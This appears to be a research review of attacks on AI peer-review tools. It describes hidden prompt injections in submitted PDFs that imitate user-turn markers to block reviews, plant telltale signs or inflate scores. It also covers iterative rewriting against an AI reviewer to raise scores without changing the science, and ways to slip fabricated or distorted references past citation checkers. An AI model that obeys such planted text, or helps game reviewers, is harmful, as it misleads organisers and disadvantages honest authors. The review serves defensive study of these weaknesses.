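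Collu and colleagues suspect that the instructions failed for two reasons. They told the model to disregard the reviewer's request, and the model resolved the conflict by following the reviewer. They also lacked the markers that software uses to show who is speaking. The researchers therefore wrote texts that read like further requests from the reviewer and began with an imitation of the marker that opens a user's turn. This approach fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe, in which a model attributes text to the wrong source.

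The researchers wrote blocking texts to stop the model from producing a review by making it respond to an apparent personal crisis instead. They wrote detection texts to make it include a telltale sign that a model had processed the PDF, and exploitation texts to get a high score or a favourable review. They tested two versions each of the detection and exploitation texts, submitting thousands of requests by hand through the ordinary chat services in 2025.

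| | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers tested | 26 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Block: no valid review | 100% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Detect: telltale sign appears (two versions) | 78%, 35% | 100%, 99% | 63%, 49% | Not tested |
| Average clean score out of 10 | 7.93 | 6.40 | 7.23 | Not reported |
| Exploit: average score with the text (two versions) | 9.79, 9.01 | 9.39, 8.22 | 7.78, 8.19 | Not tested |

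o3 was a newer reasoning model and a stricter reviewer than GPT-4o, but it was at least as easy to manipulate. One exploitation text raised its average score by almost three points. Collu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning may have made it pay more attention to everything in the file, including the hidden text. With only two papers, the result says little about how often this would happen across a conference.

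Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the texts written for the other models. The researchers tried dozens of variations before they found one that blocked all 40 reviews. They had modelled it on the format of an earlier Claude model's standing instructions. They never tested whether hidden text could raise the scores Claude Sonnet 4 gave. A single PDF containing versions for three model families still blocked every review from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so keeping the choice of model secret would have given organisers little protection against these attacks.

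Removing the imitation markers cut the success rate of one detection text on GPT-4o from at least 90% to 5% or less on both papers tested, but the blocking text still worked in 93% of trials on one paper and 80% on the other. Collu and colleagues did not repeat this test for the exploitation texts, so it is unclear whether those worked better than the real-world wordings because of the markers, the phrasing or both.

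Hidden instructions also work better when they suit the paper. One text, meant to detect AI-written reviews, instructed GPT-4o to mention an irrelevant mathematical theorem. The theorem appeared in 80% of reviews of a highly theoretical paper but only 3% of reviews of a paper with no theory. The model seems less likely to follow a request that would look out of place in the review.

Specific instructions can change more of a review than general ones. When Zhu and colleagues aimed instructions at particular fields of the review form, GPT-5-mini changed the weaknesses it listed as well as its ratings. An author could therefore gain by getting even a tool that gave no score, such as the AAAI-26 reviewer, to leave out a serious flaw.

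Length may also help hidden instructions work. Collu and colleagues tested a 155-word text by Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) that had no imitation markers. It raised GPT-4o's scores, but by less than Collu and colleagues' own shorter texts did. Lin reports that average scores rose from 5.34 to 7.99 in the 2024 experiment.

Sahoo and colleagues compared a wider range of instructions, hidden in white one-point type on the last page. Some used disguised wording, some presented the review as a different task, such as debugging software, and some claimed that experts or the public had endorsed the paper. Disguised wording produced the largest score increases among open-weight models. It raised the scores given by Gemma 3 27B by more than 12 points out of 35.

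Some of these increases may not be due to the instruction's content. Tulu 3 8B's scores rose by about 7.2 points in response to many quite different techniques. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in which the model defaults to one verdict. Such a model would be unsuitable for conference reviewing, since almost any unusual text might trigger the breakdown.

### Acceptance rates in ten models

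Keuper's experiment covered far more papers than Collu and colleagues' and used a much simpler text. Keuper converted 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024 to markdown and asked ten models to fill in the conference's review form. Each model reviewed the papers in three conditions: without an added text, with two sentences praising the paper and asking for high scores, and with two sentences condemning it and asking for low ones. The table shows the share of papers rated "borderline accept" or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

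| Model | No added text | Favourable text | Unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% |
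| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

With the favourable text added, GPT-5-mini went from accepting about half of the papers to accepting all of them. For most other models that followed the text, the increase was small because they already accepted nearly everything. In the detailed results, only two of the ten models, Mistral Medium and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, have acceptance rates above 95% without an added text, although Keuper's abstract reports such rates for "many models". GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro are at 94%.

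The unfavourable text cut Mistral Medium's acceptance rate from 99% to zero, while the favourable text raised it by only one percentage point. A test that used only the favourable text might have suggested that the model was resistant. An organiser who tests a model that already accepts most papers should therefore include an instruction that lowers scores, even though authors would have no reason to put one in their own papers.

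DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 hardly reacted to either text, but they also reviewed poorly. Between 56% and 70% of their ratings were numbers that are not on the ICLR form, most often 4, and their summaries of the papers were poor. Keuper suggests that models which follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. If so, a conference that chose a less capable model for protection would also get worse reviews.

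The added text affected the content of the reviews as well as the scores. Keuper measured how similar the reviews were in meaning to those written by humans. The added text barely changed the summaries but measurably altered the lists of strengths and weaknesses. Reviews written under the favourable text seemed to move closer to the human ones, so an area chair could not expect a manipulated review to look strange.

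### Why the results conflict

Three of the studies tested GPT-5-mini and got very different results. Since the model is the same, the differences must come mainly from how the researchers set up the tests.

| | Papers | Where the text was | What the model was told about reviewing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024 | In front of the converted paper | The conference accepts fewer than 25% of papers | Share rated "borderline accept" or better rose from 54% to 100% |
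| Zhu and colleagues | 1,441 from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 | Embedded in the paper | Be critical, and compare the paper with a reference paper for each score | General request: average rose from 6.86 to 7.21. Request aimed at the rating: 30% of papers got a 10 |
| Sahoo and colleagues | 50 documents, 15 of them empty templates | White type on the last page | Score seven criteria from 0 to 5 | Two techniques raised the total by 1.84 and 1.60 points out of 35 |

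The position of the text probably explains part of the gap. In the main experiment, Keuper placed it before the converted paper, at the very start of the user's message, rather than hiding it in the PDFs. A model could easily mistake a sentence there for the reviewer's own request. The separate test of file conversion showed that an author can produce similar input by hiding text above the title, but only if the tool extracts text. Sahoo and colleagues put their text at the end of a long document, where a model was less likely to mistake it for the reviewer's request.

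The choice of measure also exaggerates the difference. On ICLR's 2024 scale, "borderline reject" is 5 and "borderline accept" is 6. If the 46% of papers that GPT-5-mini had rejected had each risen from 5 to 6, its acceptance rate would have reached 100% while its average score rose by only 0.46 points. That increase is not far above the 0.35 points that Zhu and colleagues found for a general request, though it is the smallest consistent with Keuper's figures, and the actual increase may well have been larger.

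The reviewer's prompt also affects whether hidden instructions work. Lin found that the hidden texts from the preprints did not change a model's output when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. However, demanding prompts are not a dependable defence. Keuper told the models that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of papers, but several still accepted all of them. Tomorrow's Publisher reports that stricter prompts also did not consistently prevent manipulation in a *JAMA Network Open* experiment with simulated medical reviews, though it does not name the three AI systems tested. In some conditions, hidden text raised acceptance recommendations from none to nearly all. The systems also found fewer scientific flaws when the text was present.

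The baseline also depends on the papers used. Most of these studies use rejected ICLR submissions because ICLR publishes them, but researchers who need the source files often take a later version from arXiv. The clean papers in *Beyond Imitation* scored above the borderline for acceptance, even though ICLR had rejected them. Their authors had probably improved many of them after receiving reviews, so a high clean score on such a paper doesn't necessarily mean the model is too lenient.

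Models still differ when the set-up is the same. In Sahoo and colleagues' tests, the two techniques that raised the scores GPT-5-mini gave by 1.84 and 1.60 points changed the larger GPT-5's scores by 0.34 and −0.10. Conferences that use a small version of a model to save money may therefore be less protected than tests of the full version suggest.

In the studies by Collu, Keuper, Zhu, Sahoo and their colleagues, the newest model tested was Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. GPT-5's resistance gives some reason to expect better results from later models, but o3 did worse than GPT-4o, so a newer model is not always safer. All of these studies used fixed texts that people had written or adapted from known techniques. An attacker could instead use software to optimise the wording against a particular AI reviewer, so a model that ignores all the published texts could still be vulnerable.

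## Rewriting a paper to raise its AI score without changing the science

Authors can also raise an AI reviewer's score without hiding anything. They reword and reframe the paper without changing its methods, data or results, and keep the version the model rates highest. In an experiment on more than 500 preprints, this kind of rewriting raised the scores from three models by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. Searching the file for hidden text doesn't detect it, because every change is visible and looks like ordinary revision.

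### How repeated reviews become an attack

Authors can reasonably use a chatbot's review to find and fix problems in a draft. This becomes an attack when the author cares only about the score. The author requests a review, changes the wording, requests another review, and keeps the new version if it scores higher, and the conference sees only the final version.

An author can raise a paper's score by choosing the highest-scoring of many versions, even if none of them is misleading. Suppose rewording an abstract typically moves a model's score half a point up or down, without making it better or worse for a human reader. Rewriting it once gains nothing on average, but an author who tries 30 wordings and submits the highest-scoring one can expect to gain about a point, if the scores follow a bell curve.

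Part of the score gain from rewriting a paper may be luck, since a model can score the same file differently from one run to the next. A lucky score is unlikely to recur when the conference runs its own review, but wording that the model consistently scores higher will still help the author. Researchers therefore average several reviews of each version before comparing versions.

Conference rules generally permit this kind of editing. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei, et al., 2026) quotes ICML 2026's call for papers, which lets authors use LLMs for writing and research but strictly forbids prompt injection. Authors remain responsible for everything in the paper, so an invented result is misconduct even if an LLM added it.

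The same loop can also improve the science. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) describes ARIS, an AI research agent that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight through repeated review and revision. ARIS also ran more than 20 experiments and removed claims the evidence didn't support, so the paper probably deserved some of the increase. But in *Review Arcade*, a study cited by Wang and colleagues, revising papers against an LLM reviewer did not consistently improve their evaluations.

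### Rewriting the whole presentation

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tested the attack on unpublished arXiv preprints in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted up to April 2026. They excluded papers with very low or very high AI scores. To keep the science the same, they divided each paper into three parts:

- **Free:** the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. An AI agent could rewrite these, but could not add scientific claims that the original paper didn't support.
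- **Limited:** the descriptions of methods and the analysis of results. The agent could rephrase and reorganise these but had to preserve the facts.
- **Fixed:** the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results.

The AI reviewer first wrote three reviews of the original PDF under ICLR's official guidelines. The agent then had up to eight rounds to get better ones. In each round it listed the praise and complaints in the reviews, chose edits in response, rewrote the paper and obtained three new reviews. A judge model compared these with the original reviews. The agent kept the revision only if it passed that comparison and beat the best version so far on a measure that combined the score with the judge's verdict. In the main experiment, the same model was both attacker and reviewer.

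| AI reviewer | Average clean score | Average after rewriting | Score shift | Papers that gained at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | +1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | +1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | +0.91 | 58.4% |

The attack success rate averaged 75.1% across the three models. Random variation in scoring explains little of this, because repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points. All three are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

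GPT-5-mini may be less resistant than the table suggests. The models had to choose from ICLR's ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a rise of one step adds two points to a paper rated 3 but only one point to a paper rated 5. GPT-5-mini gave the unaltered papers higher scores than the Claude models did, so the same one-step rise would often have added fewer points.

On this scale, 6 is the lowest rating that favours acceptance. The average scores from both Claude models stayed below 6 after the attack, although some individual papers crossed that threshold. For papers with real experimental gaps, such as tests on a single dataset, scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, with most of the improvement in the first few rounds. Rewriting therefore tended to move these papers from a clear rejection to just below the acceptance threshold. That could still matter if a conference used AI scores to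 decide which papers deserve a closer look.

Yang and colleagues also compared their attack with three simpler methods on a subset of the papers. One of these, a single rewrite, imitates the method of Baumann and colleagues. Another, an abstract-only search, imitates the method in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026).

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4: score shift and success rate | Claude Sonnet 4.5: score shift and success rate |
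|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the full paper after one review | +0.33, 30.0% | +0.25, 28.3% |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | +0.46, 36.7% | +0.27, 30.0% |
| Repeated revision of the full paper with a fixed list of edits | +0.90, 53.3% | +0.55, 41.7% |
| The full attack | +1.53, 86.7% | +1.02, 73.3% |

The abstract-only method probably did worse here than it could have, because it had only eight rounds with three candidate abstracts in each. Kaneko used 32 rounds with eight candidates in each.

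The revision agent with the fixed list of edits had as many rounds and reviews as the full attack, but no instruction to exploit the reviewer. It still achieved more than half of the full attack's gain. An honest author who repeatedly revises a paper with AI feedback might therefore get much of the same benefit, so organisers can't infer intent to deceive from a high AI score.

### Why praise is easier to raise than criticism is to remove

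After every round, the judge model compared the praise and criticism in the new reviews with those in the original reviews. The praise became more favourable in 86.1% of rounds, while the criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in the rest. The criticism also became harsher in 15.8% of the rounds that raised the overall score. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is easier to get AI reviewers to see more strengths in a paper than to persuade them that its weaknesses have been resolved.

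The experiment's design may have produced some of this difference. The agent kept a revision only if praise clearly rose, but it could accept slightly harsher criticism. Later rounds started from the kept versions, which gave them an advantage in praise. The judge was also not always independent. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge throughout, including when the same model reviewed and attacked the papers, although they describe the judge as a model distinct from the reviewer and attacker. However, when they tested the judge on pairs of human reviews with clearly different ratings, it identified the direction of the difference in 85% to 97% of cases.

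One example is a paper that proposed a way to measure how well techniques for simplifying complex data preserve the data's structure. The paper tested five techniques on two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave it 3 out of 10, listing five mild strengths and six weaknesses. The rewritten paper scored 6. Its ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution each rose from 2 to 3 out of 4, although it had no new experiments.

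The original review criticized the paper for using only two datasets, which it considered too few for a leading conference. The agent described them in the rewritten paper as "complementary data regimes", and the new review repeated this phrase as praise. It still criticized the narrow range of experiments, but more mildly. Where the original review had criticized a lack of clear guidance, the new one praised "clear practical utility". Of the six original weaknesses, three disappeared and three became milder. The new review also listed two new weaknesses, both about limitations that the agent had added to the discussion.

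Yang and colleagues argue that the model mistook the appearance of addressing a limitation for resolving it. The two datasets are a convincing example, because redescribing them adds no evidence. Other changes are less clear. The original review noted that the paper had no analysis of computational complexity, and the one the agent added to the discussion may have been a proper answer. The agent also restated an existing mathematical relationship as a formal proposition with a proof, although proofs were in the fixed part of the paper. The case shows how reframing can work, but reframing did not produce the whole three-point rise.

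### Rewriting only the abstract

An author may be able to raise a paper's AI score by rewriting only the abstract. Kaneko had one model write alternative abstracts while another reviewed the full paper with each of them. The first model used the previous abstracts and their scores to write the next set. Software discarded any abstract whose meaning differed too much from the original or whose language looked unnatural. The search could take 2,048 reviews for a single paper.

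The AI reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the test set had 128 papers for each of five conferences. Under ICLR's guidelines, the attack raised the average score from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the attacking model and the set-up. The same number of ordinary paraphrases, written without feedback on scores, raised it only to 4.6. Kaneko selected papers with low AI scores, so part of the rise would probably have occurred without an attack. The gap between the attack and the ordinary paraphrases is therefore better evidence of the attack's effect than the total rise.

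Three doctoral students compared 64 of the original abstracts with their rewritten versions. On a scale where 2 means exactly the same meaning, their average ratings were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases.

Another team tried a much cheaper search against newer models, GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The team tested it on 100 papers: 40 rejected ICLR submissions, 40 rejected papers from a conference for AI-written research, and 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. Rewriting an abstract took about five minutes and cost about $1 for a typical conference paper. The strongest version of the attack significantly raised the rating of about 38% of papers. It succeeded on more than half of the papers the AI had first clearly rejected, but on fewer than 30% of borderline ones.

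On papers where the attack succeeded, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points and GPT 5.4 Mini's by 0.88. These averages exclude the papers on which the attack failed, so they aren't comparable with the 1.21 points that Yang and colleagues report for all papers.

The journal papers' scores were harder to raise. The attack succeeded on four papers (20%) with Gemini 3 Flash and one (5%) with GPT 5.4 Mini. The team suggests that length may explain this, since the abstract made up about 1.5% of a journal paper but 3.5% of a conference paper. Journals may therefore be safer from changes to the abstract alone, but this is little evidence of what rewriting their much longer introductions and discussions would do.

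Even smaller edits can raise LLM review scores. Baumann and colleagues explain that *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) could do this by swapping characters and replacing words with synonyms in chosen parts of a paper. Kaneko objects that such edits can alter the meaning, so a changed score may simply reflect different content. A human reviewer would also notice misspelled words more easily than a well-written new abstract.

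### One quick rewrite, and what it can add

Baumann and colleagues tested the least demanding version of the attack. For each of 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, they gave an LLM the paper's source and one AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. This cost about $0.25 per paper. They used four prompts and two rewriting models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and then had those two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the rewritten papers. Across the 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. With every reviewer, more papers gained points than lost them.

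Most of the changes were stylistic. On average, the edits to a paper added about 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed about 29. They added about 34 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. But Baumann and colleagues also found fabricated science when they examined five papers that had gained at least one point. One paper had a new ablation study (a test of how a method performs when its parts or settings change) with invented accuracy figures. Another had a new theorem without a proof.

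The prompts invited such inventions by telling the rewriting model to deal with every weakness and add missing content without giving it new data. Presentation therefore can't account for all of the 0.45 points, although Wang and colleagues describe these rewrites as leaving the scientific content unchanged. The inventions may well concern organisers more than the scores do. An author who asks a chatbot to fix every problem raised in a review, and doesn't check the result, could unknowingly submit fabricated experiments.

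### Rewrites that work on other models

An author usually doesn't know which model a conference or reviewer will use. Yang and colleagues tested whether papers rewritten to score higher with one model also score higher with the other two. The table shows the average score shift for each pairing.

| Rewritten for | Reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4 | Reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reviewed by GPT-5-mini |
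|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

Scores rose by an average of 1.42 points when the author had rewritten the paper for the model that reviewed it, and by 0.88 points when the author had rewritten it for a different model, so about 60% of the gain transferred. The choice of reviewing model could matter more than the choice of model used to prepare the paper. For example, papers rewritten for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more when Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed them than when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Rewriting for GPT-5-mini barely raised scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an author can't rely on the gain transferring between every pair of models.

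Rewrites also raised scores when the AI reviewer was given different instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored papers optimised under ICLR's guidelines 0.60 points higher than the originals under NeurIPS's guidelines and 0.53 points higher under ICML's, both on six-point scales.

Kaneko found a similar pattern for abstracts. Across five conferences with different rating scales, the average score was 2.7 before the attack. It rose to between 4.2 and 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search, and to between 3.2 and 3.8 with other reviewers. Scores that were high by chance during the search can't explain the rise with the other reviewers, which took no part in it. The team that rewrote abstracts for GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash also tested them on the larger GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fewer attacks succeeded when the reviewing model or prompt changed, but the successful ones raised ratings by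 about as much as before.

Keeping the model secret therefore reduces the expected gain but doesn't remove it. Models also tend to favour text written by themselves or related models. Baumann and colleagues cite this preference to explain why the two GPT reviewers, which received papers rewritten by GPT models, tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. An author who correctly guesses the developer but not the exact model may still have an advantage.

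### Papers with broken or invented science

The attacks described so far usually polish the text of a real study, but *BadScientist* (2025) used an AI agent to write papers without running any experiments. LLM reviewers still assessed some of them favourably, according to Wang and colleagues. These papers are much harder to defend than reworded ones, because nobody could call them clearer versions of sound work.

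Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer reacts when a paper's evidence no longer supports its claims. They started with 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and made 931 altered versions. In 391 of these, they broke a link between a claim and its support. The other 540 were controls, with edits that left the paper's soundness intact, because even a trivial edit may change an LLM's review slightly.

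Wang and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in scores, tone or topics covered between the AI reviews of papers with broken arguments and those of the controls. Reviewers that checked the argument should have given the broken papers clearly worse reviews. The AI reviewers did react to irrelevant changes in wording. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that they missed every flaw, and some flaws may have been hard for anyone to notice. The combination is still worrying, because a reviewer that responds to wording but not to missing support rewards the edits that are easiest to make.

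The AAAI-26 system found 64% of the flaws inserted to test it, which looks better than what Dycke and Gurevych found, but the two tests measured different things. The AAAI-26 test checked whether a review mentioned a particular flaw, and the system had separate stages for evaluations and correctness. Dycke and Gurevych compared whole reviews and scores. A tool may find a flaw when a stage of its workflow looks for one, yet miss it or give it little weight in a general review of the same paper.

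### The objection that this is only good writing

Reviewers are supposed to reward authors for explaining their work clearly, and ICLR's review form has a separate rating for presentation. If a rewritten paper is easier to understand, it may deserve a higher score. Yang and colleagues accept that better writing can justify a better review, but argue that it can't explain all of their results.

Part of their argument is based on which edits worked. The agent kept 49.3% of the rounds in which it repositioned the paper against related work and 44.9% of those in which it expanded the discussion. It kept 29.8% of rounds with changes to tables and 27.8% of those with local polishing of the prose, close to the overall rate of 30.8%. If clearer sentences were the main cause of the higher scores, polishing should have helped more. This evidence is only suggestive, because the agent often combined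 several kinds of edit in one round. A better account of related work can also help readers as much as a better sentence does.

The abstract experiment with GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash provides stronger evidence. When an attack succeeded, the ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than the rating for presentation, even though a new abstract can't make the paper's experiments sounder. The rewritten abstracts also scored no higher than the originals on an automatic measure of fluency, and those from the most successful strategy scored slightly lower.

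Kaneko found that paraphrasing an optimised abstract again, this time without trying to raise its score, removed part of the gain. This suggests that some of the gain depended on particular wording rather than on what the abstract tells a reader.

Baumann and colleagues reply to the objection differently. They agree that AI can make papers more readable, but point out that their rewriting was fully automatic and added no experiments. They also found that the rewritten papers became more alike, with the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions rising by 6.5%. If authors all write for the same AI reviewer, that reviewer could influence how papers are written as well as which ones are accepted. This is a reason to worry about the practice even if each paper becomes clearer, though it doesn't show that any individual author did something wrong.

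Wang and colleagues treat a revision as clearer writing if it improves the work or makes it easier to assess, and as manipulation if it changes the judgement without any change in what the evidence supports. By this standard, a paragraph comparing a method with earlier ones helps the reviewer if it explains the difference, but is manipulation if it exaggerates it. Because the same type of edit can do either, someone has to compare the text with the science to tell which it is. Yang and colleagues conclude that no check of the text alone can do this.

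Comparing the reviews from before and after the rewriting also helps show whether a higher score is justified. If the second review no longer calls the method section confusing, the writing probably became clearer. But an objection to the small number of datasets should remain if none were added, and a score that rises because it disappeared reflects work that nobody did. The exception is when the first reviewer may have misunderstood the paper and objected unfairly, in which case a specialist would have to decide which review was right.

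### What holding the content fixed can prove

Even when the content is the same, a higher score shows only that the tool is sensitive to presentation, not which score was correct. The tool may have underrated the original paper because it was badly written, and scored the rewritten version correctly. Researchers would need an independent judgement of the paper's quality to settle this.

Keeping the content the same is also difficult. Yang and colleagues asked three people to compare 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which. Only 20 of the 30 pairs had average scores above the study's threshold for preserved content. On a scale from 0 to 2, the experimental set-up scored 1.93 and the method 1.87, so these had hardly changed. The results and evidence scored 1.60. The conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97, so the annotators typically considered them partly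 different.

Yang and colleagues see this as consistent with unchanged science, because the parts with the lowest scores were closely tied to the framing. But what a paper claims to have shown is part of its scientific content. If the rewriting strengthened the claims while the evidence stayed the same, a careful reviewer should have become more critical. The higher AI scores would then be more worrying than a simple preference for good prose, but they would not result from presentation alone. A safer conclusion is that the experiments and data stayed nearly the same while the claims often changed.

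### Whether wording sways human reviewers too

Human reviewers may also respond to confident claims and a well-framed introduction. In the studies by Yang, Kaneko, Baumann and their colleagues, people checked what the rewriting had changed, but they did not score the original and rewritten papers as reviewers would, so these studies can't show that AI reviewers are easier to sway than people. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that both human reviewers and LLM judges are sensitive to features such as citations, style and framing.

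Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that human review is also inconsistent, as experiments at NeurIPS suggest that other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But they argue that human errors differ from person to person and partly cancel out, while different models tend to make the same errors. In their sample of 60 papers, the correlation between scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.49, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers. Some of the agreement between models may reflect the papers' real qualities, but it also means that wording that raises one model's score is more likely to raise another's, so a second AI review gives less protection than a second human review would.

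The most important difference between AI and human reviewers is probably that authors can practise on a model. They can't ask their human reviewers to score 30 versions of the abstract before the deadline. Even an AI reviewer that was no easier to sway than a human would be easier to exploit, because anyone with access to a similar model could search in advance for changes that raise its score.

It is unclear how often such a search would change a conference's decision. Wang and colleagues summarise a study which found that ICLR 2024 papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. The study had to infer which reviews involved AI, and it didn't examine rewritten papers. Still, the result suggests that a lenient AI-assisted review can matter most for papers near the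 acceptance threshold, where the rewritten papers with real experimental gaps tended to end up.

Withholding the AI's score from decision-makers, as AAAI-26 did, would not fully solve the problem. An author can still test rewrites on a public model that gives scores, and the rewriting changes the strengths and weaknesses the AI lists as well as the score. In Yang and colleagues' example, an area chair who received only the text of the second review would have read that the experiments were comprehensive, even though they used the same two datasets as before the rewrite.

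## Deceiving citation checkers

Citation checkers can often catch references to papers that don't exist, but they are much less useful against references to real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. They also flag many sound references, so people have to check the results. Most published tests use references that AI tools got wrong by accident, or imitations of such errors, so they give little evidence of how well a checker would resist deliberate deception.

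### How a checker works

LLMs sometimes produce references to works that don't exist, known as hallucinated references. Developers built most of today's checkers to find these, and the tools follow roughly the same steps:

1. Software finds the reference list in the PDF and splits it into entries.
2. It divides each entry into a title, authors, venue, year and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication).
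3. It looks for the work in bibliographic databases. Common ones are Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and the search indexes OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and DBLP.
4. It may search the web for works that the databases lack.
5. Rules or an LLM compare the reference with the search results and flag mismatches.
6. People check the flagged references.

Some tools skip steps. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool that compares only titles, using stored copies of three databases. It runs offline and without generative AI, so a confidential manuscript never leaves the reviewer's laptop. Stringhini and Blackburn built Hallucinator and used it as conference chairs (*Is This the Real Life?*). Hallucinator compares titles and authors and can search the web. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to extract the references, plan the searches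 and make the final decision.

The tools above check whether the cited work exists and whether its details are right, but not whether it supports the claim, so a reference can pass every check and still mislead the reader.

The table lists the ways to deceive a checker and how far the evidence for each goes.

| Route | Steps it affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A reference list that the software can't extract properly | 1 and 2 | Accidental failures shown, deliberate use inferred |
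| A real work with an altered detail | 3 and 5 | Shown with artificial errors; also found in real papers, where the intent is unknown |
| A real work that doesn't support the claim | None, unless the tool checks support | Inferred from what the tools compare |
| False records in databases | 3 and 6 | Planting shown, effect on citation checkers inferred |
| A web page with false information | 4 and 5 | Shown against fact-checking systems, inferred for citation checkers |
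| An instruction to the LLM on a web page | 4 and 5 | Shown against a search chatbot, inferred for citation checkers |
| Many false alarms that wear out the human checkers | 6 | False alarms measured, deliberate use inferred |

### References that the software can't extract

Extraction errors can make real references look fabricated and hide the fabricated ones. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) withdraws an earlier finding that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on LLMs led to no existing work. The earlier audit extracted the references from PDFs, and lost spaces and stray text damaged valid identifiers. The new audit used the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

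The first audit flagged 939 references but none of the 13 fabricated ones. It extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and three of those 16 contained nine of the fabricated references.

An author could cause such a failure on purpose, for example by altering the PDF's text layer so that the software checks a different reference list from the one people see. The published tests of these tools don't cover this attack. A tool that finds no references won't report any errors, so an organiser should at least treat an empty or unusually short list as a failed check.

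### Real works with altered details

İlter calls nine of the 13 fabricated references chimeric, meaning that they combine parts of real publications into a description of one that doesn't exist. For example, ContrastiveMix is a real method from a short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang on searching for information across languages. One survey cited the paper with a different subtitle, about understanding spoken language, and credited it to Lin, Chen and Liu.

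Such references can pass simple checks. İlter's automatic first pass classed eight of the 13 fabricated references as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Two of the chimeric references had the correct arXiv identifiers of the works they distorted, so a tool that only checked whether the identifiers existed would have accepted them.

An attacker could alter the title in a citation to make a real work seem more relevant to a claim, or alter the author names to credit someone else. If anyone noticed, the change would look like a mistake. İlter could not tell whether the authors, an LLM or faulty reference software had produced the chimeric references, so these references don't prove deception.

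Title matching is weak against small changes in long titles. HalluCiteChecker accepts a title if its characters are at least 90% similar to those of a title in the database. Replacing a four-letter word can reduce the similarity to 84% in a 25-character title, which the tool would flag, but only to about 93% in a 60-character title, which it would accept. İlter reduced this problem by also requiring every longer word in the title to have a close counterpart.

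Comparing authors helps, but the evidence is mixed on how much. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a checker on 100 invented references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. It labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and six as verified. The titles often resembled real ones, and mismatched authors exposed most of the fakes. In İlter's audit, however, an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. Five had titles so altered that the search never found the real work, so there were no authors to compare.

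The way a tool combines its comparisons can create further gaps. Neralla and colleagues' checker gives the title 60% of the total score, the authors 25% and the venue 15%. A reference with a perfect title and venue but entirely wrong authors would score 75 out of 100, which counts as a partial match. If the authors or venue are missing, the tool uses the title's score in their place, so an incomplete reference can score higher than a wrong one.

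### Real works that don't support the claim

The simplest way to deceive a tool that only checks whether references exist is to cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Stringhini and Blackburn consider such references a more insidious problem than invented ones. They see it as an old problem that AI has made larger, and they plan to work on it next.

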